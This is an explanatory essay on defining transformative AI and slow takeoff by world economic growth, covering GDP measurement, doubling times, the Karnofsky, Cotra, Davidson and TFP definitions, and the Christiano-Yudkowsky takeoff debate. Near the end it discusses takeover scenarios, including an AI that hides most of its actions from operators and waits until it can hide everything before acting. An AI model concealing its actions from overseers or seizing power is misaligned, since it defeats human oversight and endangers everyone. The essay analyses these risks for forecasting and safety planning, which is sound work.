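# Defining transformative AI and slow takeoff by economic growth, and what those definitions can miss

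## World output, its growth rate and the idea of an AI takeoff

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI takeoff is the passage from AI with modest effects on the world to AI with overwhelming effects. Both terms began as loose comparisons but have since been defined numerically, using the growth rate of the world economy. Under one well-known definition, AI is transformative if it can raise that rate about tenfold. Under another, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Understanding either definition requires some knowledge of how economists measure output and how fast it has grown so far.

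### Output and real growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Paul Krugman and Robin Wells's introductory textbook excludes intermediate goods, which firms buy to make something else, to avoid double counting. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it is not counted again. The book gives three ways to calculate GDP: adding up the value that each producer adds, the spending on final products, or the incomes that firms pay out. In principle the three totals are equal, because whatever a buyer spends on a final product becomes someone's income.

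Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the same quantity for the whole world. Adding up countries' output requires converting their currencies, and the choice of method shifts the result a little. The headline figures in the International Monetary Fund's twice-yearly *World Economic Outlook* (2026) weight countries by what their money buys at home. This gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as India and usually makes world growth look slightly higher than it does at market exchange rates, which the report uses in a separate table of forecasts.

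The money value of output can rise because an economy produces more or because prices go up. Suppose an economy makes only bread, and sells 100 loaves at $2 one year and 100 loaves at $2.20 the next. Nominal output, measured in current prices, has risen 10%. Real output, which removes the effect of price changes, is unchanged. Over long periods, the gap between the two is large even when inflation is moderate. CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Aggregate demand and the multiplier model*, a chapter of a free textbook, plots both for the United Kingdom from 1980 to 2022, and real output rises much more slowly. From here on, growth means real growth.

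With one good, real growth is just the growth in the number of loaves. With millions of goods, statisticians need a way to combine the growth of haircuts with the growth of microchips, and they do it by weighting each good by its share of spending. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the rule out for consumption, and the same principle carries over to output as a whole:

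g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here g is overall real growth, g₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good, s₁ is the share of all spending that goes to it, and so on for the other goods, with the shares adding up to one. In Trammell's example, a good takes 20% of spending, so a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to the total.

Under this rule, a good can become vastly more plentiful and still add little to growth if people spend little on it. In an economy where software is 5% of spending and everything else grows at 2% a year, doubling the quantity of software in a year would contribute 5 percentage points to growth and everything else 1.9, for a total of about 7%. That would be a boom by normal standards, but far short of the tenfold acceleration in the definitions. For the whole economy to grow at 30% while half of spending goes on things that grow at 2%, the other half would have to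 grow at 58%. (These sums hold the shares fixed through the year, which is a simplification when quantities change so much.) The shares also change from year to year. When a good becomes cheap, people often end up spending a smaller part of their income on it, so its weight falls as its quantity rises, a pattern related to what economists call the Baumol effect.

### From growth rates to doubling times

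AI forecasters often speak of how long output takes to double, because small differences in a yearly rate are hard to picture. At a constant growth rate g, output after t years is (1 + g)ᵗ times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so that 3% is 0.03.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's | Why the rate matters |
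|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 | roughly the recent pace |
| 19% | about 4 years | 5.7 | a four-year doubling |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 13.8 | ten times the recent pace |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 | a one-year doubling |

As the third column shows, a decade of growth at 3% a year leaves the world about a third richer. A decade at 19% leaves it nearly six times as rich, a rise that would take almost sixty years at 3%. Growth of 100% a year for a decade would be so far outside experience that it is hard to say what goods the world would be producing. Nobody can confirm a one-year doubling until the year is over and the accounts are published.

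### The long record

For almost all of history, output grew far more slowly than 3% a year. The evidence is thin, since nobody kept national accounts before modern times. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) uses a Wikipedia series that draws mostly on 1998 estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. In the last millennia before farming, output in that series was growing so slowly that it would have taken about 45,000 years or more to double. It then doubled between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, a period that includes the beginnings of agriculture, at about 0.01% a year, and doubled again by 3,000 BC, at about 0.07% a year. World output fell between 1100 and 1300, then doubled over roughly the next three centuries, at about 0.2% a year.

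As the world industrialised, the growth rate appears to have risen at least tenfold, from that last figure to today's 3%. The exact multiple is uncertain because the early numbers are educated guesses and the answer depends on which centuries are compared, but the growth rate clearly rose. The source of growth also changed. Trammell points out that world output once grew mainly because there were more people, but since birth rates fell it has grown mainly because each person has more, and newer, things.

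World growth has been steady in modern times. It averaged 3.7% over 2000–2019, according to NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026), a brokerage's summary of IMF figures. In October 2026 the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). In December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). It takes a severe shock to push growth far from this range, such as the pandemic, when world output fell by 2.7% according to Mint's *IMF outlook* (2026), an opinion column.

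AI already contributes to these figures, chiefly through spending on the equipment and buildings it runs on. The OECD also estimated that, at current levels of adoption, the use of AI might add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, provided that people come to use it more widely and intensively. If the top of that range were added in full to world output growth, the rate would rise from 3.2% to 3.8%, and output would double in about 19 years instead of 22. An economist would call that a big effect, but 3.8% is still far below 30%.

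It is puzzling that growth stayed so level through electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Trammell's tentative explanation follows from the weighting rule. When goods become extremely abundant, they drop out of people's budgets, and spending moves to newer goods that are still scarce. For example, anyone with a browser can open unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so the supply of old stories has in effect exploded. But readers spend their money on new books, so the average reflects the slower growth in new books. If he is right, growth can hold steady at 3% even while the economy changes a great deal.

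### What "takeoff" was meant to settle

AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI's move from having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Later writers use "slow" for much quicker takeoffs, which can mislead newcomers. A takeoff in which output doubles in four years and then in one is slow by the doubling definition, but could easily be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

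The argument over speed is older than either definition. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson expected a change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which one invention led to another over decades or centuries, with no moment when "industrialization happened". Yudkowsky thought that once AI was roughly human-like, it would far surpass people within a few hours to a few years. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their designers intend, argued for a gradual takeoff, though he still gave a fast one about one chance in three.

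He reasoned that if someone can build a remarkable technology this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, which would still have been worth a lot of money. So AI that greatly speeds up the economy should come before AI that upends it, and the speedup should be visible. Yudkowsky replied that progress can be perfectly smooth on one measure and still surprise people who are watching another. The essay illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its climb from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its climb from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of improvement is the same.

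The debate about growth curves reflected a practical worry about whether the world will have years of visible, growing AI effects before the most powerful systems arrive. With years of warning, researchers can test systems somewhat below human level, see how they fail and improve their methods, while governments have time to understand what is coming and respond. Many companies and states would shape the outcome, and the process would be messy. Without warning, researchers have to work out how to make powerful AI safe before it is built, with no chance to learn by trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system may have enormous control over what happens next. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has reason to put more effort into policy and institutions, while someone who expects a fast one has reason to work on the technical problem immediately.

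"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, which must be comparable in size to those of the industrial revolution. Discussions about when AI will reach "human level" tend to turn into arguments about what intelligence is, and whether a machine that can write legal briefs but not fold laundry has any. Defining AI by its effects avoids these arguments, because the machine need not resemble a person or excel at everything. But the comparison with the industrial revolution leaves the threshold vague, so two forecasters who both predict "transformative AI by 2040" may expect quite different worlds.

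### Why growth became the yardstick

World output growth can help define both transformative AI and slow takeoff. If industrialisation raised growth something like tenfold, another tenfold rise is a reasonable stand-in for a change of that size. Growth also covers every paid use of AI, from drug discovery to warehouse work, and weights each by what buyers spend on it, so no one has to decide beforehand which uses matter.

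The people who compile GDP figures have no particular stake in arguments about AI. National statistical agencies do most of the compiling, and most of them follow a common international standard, the System of National Accounts, as the IMF's *Measuring GDP* explains. Their figures are imperfect, and forecasts built on them change. The OECD, for example, raised its growth projection for 2026 by 0.3 percentage points between September and December. Errors of that size hardly matter for telling 3% growth from 30%.

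Another reason to trust GDP is that it usually goes along with what people mean by prosperity. Trammell notes that richer countries are mostly better places to live than poorer ones at the same date, and that within one country the higher-output years tend to be better, over both short and long periods. He argues, however, that we can't infer much from these patterns about how possible futures compare when technology takes a different direction in each. A future with slower growth might be more prosperous, or more thoroughly changed, than one with faster growth.

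Trammell is writing about prosperity, but the same doubt applies to danger. The definitions tie the size and speed of AI's effects to a single economic statistic, and people who plan around them may come to rely on that statistic for timely warning. What could go badly wrong while world output is still growing at an ordinary 3% a year?

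## Definitions of transformative AI by economic growth

Definitions of transformative AI differ on whether it could already exist in a world economy growing at 3% a year. Three of the best-known definitions came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, whose staff were trying to decide how much to spend on the risks of AI, and how soon. A fourth came from three economists planning a research programme.

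### Karnofsky's comparison with past revolutions

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wrote the post because Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. The definition reflects how the organisation chose causes. Its staff tried to imagine the largest effect that work on a cause might have, which for US policy might be a change worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky wanted a category for even larger changes, and the two revolutions were the first examples he thought of.

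That wording leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI also counts as transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
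- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Neither definition includes a growth rate. Karnofsky thought that anything fitting the longer one would probably fit the shorter one too, but he admitted that even the longer one was "far from precise". Using that definition, he forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He wrote that if the probability were lower, AI would probably still have been one of the organisation's causes, but with a lower priority.

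### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), his colleague Ajeya Cotra invited comments on a much more elaborate forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She turned the comparison with the Industrial Revolution into a number, defining transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quoted this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* to argue against it, and remarked that it seemed to have become standard.

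The factor of ten comes from history. Cotra estimated that world economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. Ten times the current rate, which she put at 2 to 3%, is 20 to 30% a year.

The definition is about effects and deliberately leaves open what the software is. When Cotra discussed it with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he wondered whether this made it hard to know what she was forecasting. She agreed that the definition lacked concreteness, and said that she and her colleagues had more specific pictures in mind for strategy.

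The forecast relied mostly on one of those scenarios. Cotra estimated when someone could afford the computing power to train a single model that would cause the acceleration if copies of it were used everywhere. Her benchmark was a virtual human that could do anything a person can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She believed such a system would be enough for tenfold growth, and that a somewhat less capable one might be too.

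That belief is a claim about economics as much as about computers. It would be wrong if construction, care and other in-person work held growth down. In that case, her method would still give a date at which virtual humans become affordable, and their arrival would surely be momentous, but they wouldn't be transformative by her own definition.

Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy cared most about whether there was a good case that transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, it made sense to spend more on AI relative to other causes, and to bet on particular companies and techniques. If transformative AI was at least 40 years away, slower investments, such as working with high school students who might shape the field as adults, became more attractive.

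### Realised and potential growth

Cotra's definition includes the condition that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Her threshold therefore applies to potential growth, the growth that would happen if people used a technology wherever it was profitable. National accounts record realised growth, which is the growth that actually happens.

Cotra gave the reason in another podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The people who build a powerful system may decide not to sell it, and may instead use it to gain a military advantage, so the growth it could have produced would not appear. Growth may also be held back because firms take years to reorganise around a new tool or because governments restrict it.

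The condition matters when growth lags behind what AI could produce. Suppose a company builds a system in 2035 that could raise world growth to 25%, but legal limits and slow adoption keep growth at 4% until 2045. Transformative AI would arrive in 2035 under Cotra's definition, but not before 2045 under a definition that requires AI to have actually raised growth tenfold. The 2035 date is more useful to someone trying to prepare, because the system would have all its other capabilities from then on.

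According to a short note by Open Philanthropy on how it used the term, the Industrial Revolution followed a similar course. Its impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. On Cotra's figures, world growth did not reach about 1% until after 1850, so anyone in 1810 who judged the new machinery by world output would have seen little effect.

But potential growth has a serious drawback as a measure because nobody can observe it directly. Statistical agencies publish actual growth, and estimating what growth would have been under full adoption takes an economic model, about which economists can disagree. If world growth stays at 3%, that alone can't show that transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived.

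The written definition also leaves unclear whether "profitable" means profitable under existing law. A hospital can't profit from an AI surgeon that the law forbids it to use. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Cotra imagined developers simply selling their systems in a free market, which suggests setting many such restrictions aside. Whether they are set aside could make a large difference to potential growth in medicine, law and transport.

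Cotra's condition removes the effect of delays in adoption, but even complete adoption may not produce fast growth. If concertgoers want to hear a human pianist, replacing her with a machine isn't profitable, so the condition doesn't assume that anyone does it. Some tasks may also depend on physical processes that AI can't speed up much. As other things become cheap, spending shifts towards whatever is still slow to produce, which limits potential growth.

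### Davidson's 30% a year

The most quoted threshold comes from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30% a year and assesses whether it could happen by 2100. This defines a kind of growth rather than a kind of AI. Davidson wanted to check Cotra's forecast, which gave transformative AI about an 80% chance by 2100. He reasoned that if economics offered strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% for the rest of the century, that would also rule out transformative AI. He found no such reasons and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain.

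The 30% figure has some basis in the history of growth. According to Davidson, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A rise to 30% would be another tenfold increase.

When Davidson restated Cotra's definition, however, he left out her condition about profitable use and described transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to about 20 to 30% a year. His argument depends on this shorter version, because growth staying at 3% until 2100 would show that no AI had caused explosive growth, but not that nobody had built software that could have. The difference matters less for his main conclusion, since much of his evidence concerns what economic models predict if machines can replace workers, which is also relevant to potential growth.

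A fixed growth threshold and a multiple of the ordinary growth rate can also diverge if the ordinary rate changes. Davidson thought it quite possible that growth would slow this century, because population growth is slowing and with it the growth in the number of researchers. If the world's ordinary rate fell to 1%, a tenfold acceleration would raise it only to 10%, which would satisfy Cotra's multiple but fall far short of the 30% threshold.

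Another complication is how long fast growth has to last. A single year at 30% adds about as much to output as nine years at 3%, which is far short of an industrial revolution. Cotra told Filan that she imagined output doubling within a couple of years and growth accelerating from there, so she clearly meant more than one year of fast growth, but her definition gives no minimum. A commenter on the forum post *My attempt to think about AI timelines* suspected that some disagreements about forecasts would turn out to be about definitions if others regarded ten years of 10% growth as equal to the Industrial Revolution. Ten years at that rate would multiply output by 2.6, which takes about 32 years at 3%.

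Both thresholds apply to the whole world, so they are harder to reach than national ones would be. If a country with a quarter of world output grew at 30% while the rest of the world grew at 3%, world growth would be just under 10%. That country could have the fastest boom in history, and might gain more power over its neighbours, while world growth stayed below the bottom of Cotra's range.

### A definition by productivity

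*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2025 working paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, was written to persuade other economists to study the subject. It sets out nine "Grand Challenges" for them, including economic growth, the distribution of income, who holds decision-making power, and safety risks.

The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a definition of transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical rate. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a country doubles its number of identical factories and the workers who staff them, it produces more but its TFP stays the same. Its TFP rises when it gets more output from the factories and workers it already has.

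Growth in TFP is therefore only one part of growth in output. Economists commonly write the relation as:

g = a + αk + (1 − α)n

Here g is the growth rate of output, a is the growth rate of TFP, k and n are the growth rates of capital and labour, and α is capital's share of income, often about a third. If TFP historically grew at an illustrative 1% a year, the threshold of three to five times that rate would be 3 to 5%. If the workforce is constant and capital grows as fast as output, the equation simplifies to g = a / (1 − α), and with α at a third, output grows at 4.5 to 7.5% a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is far below Cotra's 20 to 30%.

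A low bar for transformative AI makes sense for an economist choosing what to study, because AI could disrupt wages and politics long before it raises growth tenfold. The AI company Anthropic also uses the term for much smaller changes than Cotra does. In the scenario labelled extreme in its *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, a gain of about 7% a year over four years.

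### The definitions compared

| Definition | What has to change | Where | Realised or potential | For how long | Would AI that kills or overthrows people qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Society, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | The world | Realised in the short version; partly a matter of what AI could do in the longer one | Unspecified | Yes, if the result is a change on that scale |
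| Cotra, 2020 | Output growth rises tenfold | The world | Potential | Unspecified | Only if the same software could also raise growth tenfold |
| Davidson, 2021 (explosive growth) | Output growth exceeds 30% a year | The world | Realised | Unspecified | Only if output also boomed |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | TFP growth reaches 3 to 5 times its historical rate | Unspecified | Realised, on a plain reading | No set number of years | Only if productivity growth also rose |

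The last column shows how much Cotra's condition matters. If an AI system seized power a month after its release, world growth might never rise. The system could still have been transformative by her definition, because it might have raised growth tenfold in ordinary commercial use. It would not meet Davidson's threshold unless a boom followed and someone was still measuring growth.

Suppose a company builds a system that can do all the work of AI researchers and weapons designers but has little commercial potential. People use it everywhere it is profitable, and world growth rises from 3% to 5%. This is a large effect by economists' standards. In the expert survey that Davidson cites, every respondent thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average through 2100. But 5% is far below explosive growth, and the system also fails Cotra's test because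 growth has not doubled. Her condition about adoption doesn't change this result, since adoption is already complete.

Under the TFP definition, whether the system qualifies depends on how much of the growth comes from TFP. Suppose that at first TFP contributed 1 point of the 3% growth, and more capital and labour contributed 2. If capital and labour still contribute 2 points of the 5% growth after the system arrives, TFP growth has tripled to 3%, and the system just qualifies. If firms respond by building more data centres and factories, so that capital and labour contribute 3 points, TFP growth has only doubled, and the system does not qualify. We learn little about the weapons from either result.

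Karnofsky's definitions are the only ones under which the weapons matter directly. If the weapons changed who governs the world, his short definition would very probably apply, and so would the part of the longer one about autonomous weapons. If governments locked the designs away and nothing much happened, the short definition probably wouldn't apply. Readers would have to judge how much the weapons changed the world, but that is the right thing to judge.

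A defender of the growth definitions could object that this case can't last, because a system that does AI research would soon help to build better systems, one of which would accelerate the whole economy. Cotra came to hold something like this view. In the Future of Life Institute interview, she said she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, partly because AI good only at software engineering might speed up AI research enough to set off the larger change. Her report also had a footnote on the possibility that AI could be transformative without GDP growing as the definition describes.

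If the objection is right, 5% growth is only a stage on the way to much faster growth, but the objection doesn't show how long that stage would last. On a strict reading of the tenfold test, only a later system would count as transformative, even though the weapons designer would have been at work throughout that stage.

### What the verbal definitions do better

Purely verbal definitions avoid this problem by leaving the kind of change open. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a later post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky described transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future". He focused on AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such AI might matter to anyone worried about engineered diseases or a new kind of dictatorship, whatever happens to economic output.

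The weakness is that people interpret the same words differently. Open Philanthropy found that most people who came across its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because many writers were predicting a "fourth industrial revolution" and meant something much smaller. To show the scale it had in mind, it published a chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, on which the change after the first Industrial Revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, the confusion extends to policy debates, where some writers use the term for changes like those that followed electricity and others only for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions.

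A forecast is hard to score if people can't agree on whether it came true. Even the Industrial Revolution is an ambiguous benchmark. World output nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, on common estimates, but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so someone could argue that ordinary computers have already had an effect of the required size. Karnofsky offered his longer definition as a way for people to judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived, so two careful readers could still disagree in 2036, when his 20-year forecast period ends.

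Davidson's threshold is much easier to settle, since a statistician could do it from published accounts, about a year late. Cotra's is harder to settle than it looks, because it depends on growth that may never happen. Kokotajlo thinks it is better to sharpen a somewhat vague definition that captures what we care about than to have a precise one that doesn't. That seems right for a funder deciding what to prepare for, but it isn't much help to two people who want to bet on a date.

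## Slow takeoff defined by how fast world output doubles

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one with "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it does. Takeoff is fast if output doubles in one year before it has ever doubled in four. He predicted a slow takeoff, and also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The definition depends only on the order of the doublings, so people can use it without agreeing on when powerful AI will arrive.

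Growth can be uneven over the four years. Output doubles if it grows by 5%, 10%, 25% and 40% in successive years, or by a steady 19% a year. Either way, the world has already had several years of extraordinary growth when the one-year doubling begins.

### Why Christiano expected the slower doubling first

Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI will exist before an incredibly powerful one. His argument also depends on the slightly worse AI being widely useful, and he thought its economic and military effects would be almost as large as its successor's. He expected AI that could produce, say, 50% growth a year to arrive some years before AI that could produce 100%. The most powerful systems would then emerge in a world that earlier ones had already made very strange.

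Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much six months earlier for an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have had six months of enormous profits. He made the same argument about military power. If an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less earlier, gained a smaller advantage and used it first.

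Christiano also thought that output growth was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. This separate claim could fail even if progress is gradual, for instance if an AI is good at designing weapons but has little commercial use. He thought his basic argument had a great historical record, but the biggest exception he named, nuclear weapons, fits poorly with using output growth as an indicator of military effects.

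### The dispute over the word "slow"

One heading in Christiano's essay is "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He thought he and his opponents mostly agreed about what superintelligent AI would do, but disagreed about what would happen before it. If weaker systems are already transforming the world before superintelligence arrives, AI's impact is larger and comes sooner.

Yudkowsky thought this was a disingenuous way to put it. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so the large effects they predict are further away. Christiano took the date of superintelligence as fixed and looked at the years just before it, while Yudkowsky counted forward from 2021.

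One early reader of the essay objected to the word "slow" because it evokes science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades and society has had plenty of time to adapt, whereas Christiano meant a few years.

Some critics would rather drop the terms "slow" and "fast" and have people ask directly about what they want to know, such as how far ahead of its rivals the leading developer will be, or how long researchers will have to solve the hardest safety problems. Someone could reasonably expect a tiny lead and very little time, which is "slow" on the first question and "fast" on the second.

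### Growth that speeds up smoothly

Output can accelerate without any sudden break and still fail Christiano's test. Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to some power b:

g = cYᵇ

Here Y is output, c is a constant and g is the growth rate at a given moment. If b is 0, growth is constant. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does. Solving for the time that output takes to double from any starting level Y gives:

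T = (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) / (bcYᵇ)

Doubling Y divides T by 2ᵇ, so each doubling takes 1/2ᵇ as long as the one before. At some point the economy begins a doubling that takes exactly one year, and the doubling just before it took 2ᵇ years. Takeoff is slow if that earlier doubling took at most four years, which means b is at most 2.

| b | Each doubling takes | Doubling times up to the one-year doubling, in years | Takeoff |
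|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% as long as the last | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 | Slow |
| 1 | half as long | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Slow |
| 2 | a quarter as long | 64, 16, 4, 1 | Slow, but only just |
| 3 | an eighth as long | 512, 64, 8, 1 | Fast |

This assumes that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts. If the intervals could overlap, almost any growth path would count as a slow takeoff. A four-year interval that ended just before the one-year doubling finished would include nearly all of that doubling, and a little growth in the earlier years would make up the rest.

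A slow takeoff may give very little warning. When b is 1, two years pass between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling. When b is 2, the one-year doubling starts as soon as the four-year doubling ends, before statisticians have published the accounts for the last of those four years.

The path with b equal to 3 is just as smooth as the others, but it counts as fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes discontinuous progress, which switches to a new pattern of growth, from fast progress, which can occur within a single pattern if the curve is steep enough. The post interprets Christiano as expecting AI to be a further, faster step in an existing pattern of accelerating growth.

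That reading fits the long history of world output better than it fits recent decades, when growth has stayed at about 3 to 4% a year while output has multiplied, so b has been close to zero. AI would have to restart the acceleration. No economy could follow the formula forever with b above zero, because doubling times would shrink so quickly that output would become infinite at a finite date.

### The search for historical precedents

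Christiano said he set the threshold roughly where a fast takeoff would break any plausible historical precedent. AI Impacts checked this against Wikipedia's estimates of past world output. For each date, the researchers calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for any earlier doubling that had taken at most four times as long.

They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years up to 3,000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years up to 4,000 BC, apparently without having doubled in as few as 24,000 years before. The second case is less certain because the early figures are sparse, and it depends on the very slow growth estimated for the last millennia before farming.

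The three centuries after 1300 came close to being a third exception. Output doubled in that time but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. The period fails to qualify only because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. AI Impacts suspected that it was a different sort of event anyway, since output had fallen between 1100 and 1300 and part of the later growth may have been recovery.

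The industrial revolution isn't one of the exceptions, so it would count as a slow takeoff if the test were scaled to its speed. Both exceptions occurred around the spread of farming, so they look more like one precedent than two. In the later one, a doubling that took 6,000 years was followed by one that took 1,000, a sixfold speedup that corresponds to a b of about 2.6.

This evidence is weak. The early figures are very uncertain, and AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the comparison was temporarily wrong. Still, the result led Christiano to soften his claim. He later described a fast takeoff as probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

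### Steady AI progress can look fast in output

The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy with two parts, one driven by AI and one by everything else. The AI part grows much faster but starts very small, so it barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates. In such an economy, technological progress could be slow while output changes quickly.

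Christiano replied with a simple calculation. If AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output, A, is multiplied by m every year. The first one-year doubling begins when

1 + mA = 2(1 + A), which gives A = 1 / (m − 2)

If AI output triples every year, m is 3 and the one-year doubling begins when A reaches 1, meaning AI produces as much as people do. Total output is then 2, and a year later it is 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and total output was about 1.01, so output rose 1.98 times over those four years. That is just short of a doubling, but human output would also be growing. If it grew 3% a year, total output would rise about 2.2 times and takeoff would be slow.

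If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Four years earlier, AI output was close to zero, so total output grew by a factor of only 1.13 over those four years. This is clearly a fast takeoff, even with 3% growth in human output.

| AI output is multiplied each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
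|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85 times | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98 times | On the boundary |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.33 times | Fast |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.13 times | Fast |

AI improves at a constant rate within each row, but the rows differ in how much of the change appears in total output before the doubling begins. When AI output triples every year, it raises total output by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before the doubling. When AI output grows tenfold a year, it raises total output by 1% and 11% in the last two of those years and by almost nothing earlier.

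Christiano thought at the time that the economic output of general AI systems was growing faster than threefold a year, which points to a fast takeoff in this model. But he expected the real economy to behave differently, partly because people and AI systems would produce more together than they could separately, which would bring some of the growth forward. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this effect would make takeoff clearly slow just because AI systems would handle short tasks before long ones. New computers and large experiments also take capital, which can't grow as fast as the supply of AI workers. And investment in AI might already be too large by then to keep rising at its earlier pace.

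Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but most AI systems might, which would make takeoff faster. If half of AI's work went back into research, progress could speed up noticeably once AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it was doing the work of billions. The measured speed of takeoff therefore depends on how economists value AI research relative to other mental work. Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast on some reasonable measures of output and slow on others.

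### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay in a long written exchange that September. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript two months later. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but that an AI able to build microscopic machines could push it off the trend for good.

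Yudkowsky's main objection was that having most of a technology need not bring most of its effects, or even a tenth of them. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. A nuclear reactor behaves very differently when each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times the size of the last than when it is 0.999 times the size. He also thought that a small increase in ability could cause a large change in behaviour. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything, and then to act.

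He also doubted that governments would let useful AI raise output much. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining time went to bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. If governments wanted to double output, he argued, they could already open their borders and allow more housing. He imagined that the company whose AI ended the world would also have built a truly self-driving car with the same technology, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

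Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make each system as useful as possible. He agreed that some places would refuse to build, but thought the whole world was unlikely to. He still saw room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. In his view, AI could also have a large effect on output without most people adopting it. Google already made up about 1% of the US economy, and he imagined that it and its peers might reach 10 to 20%.

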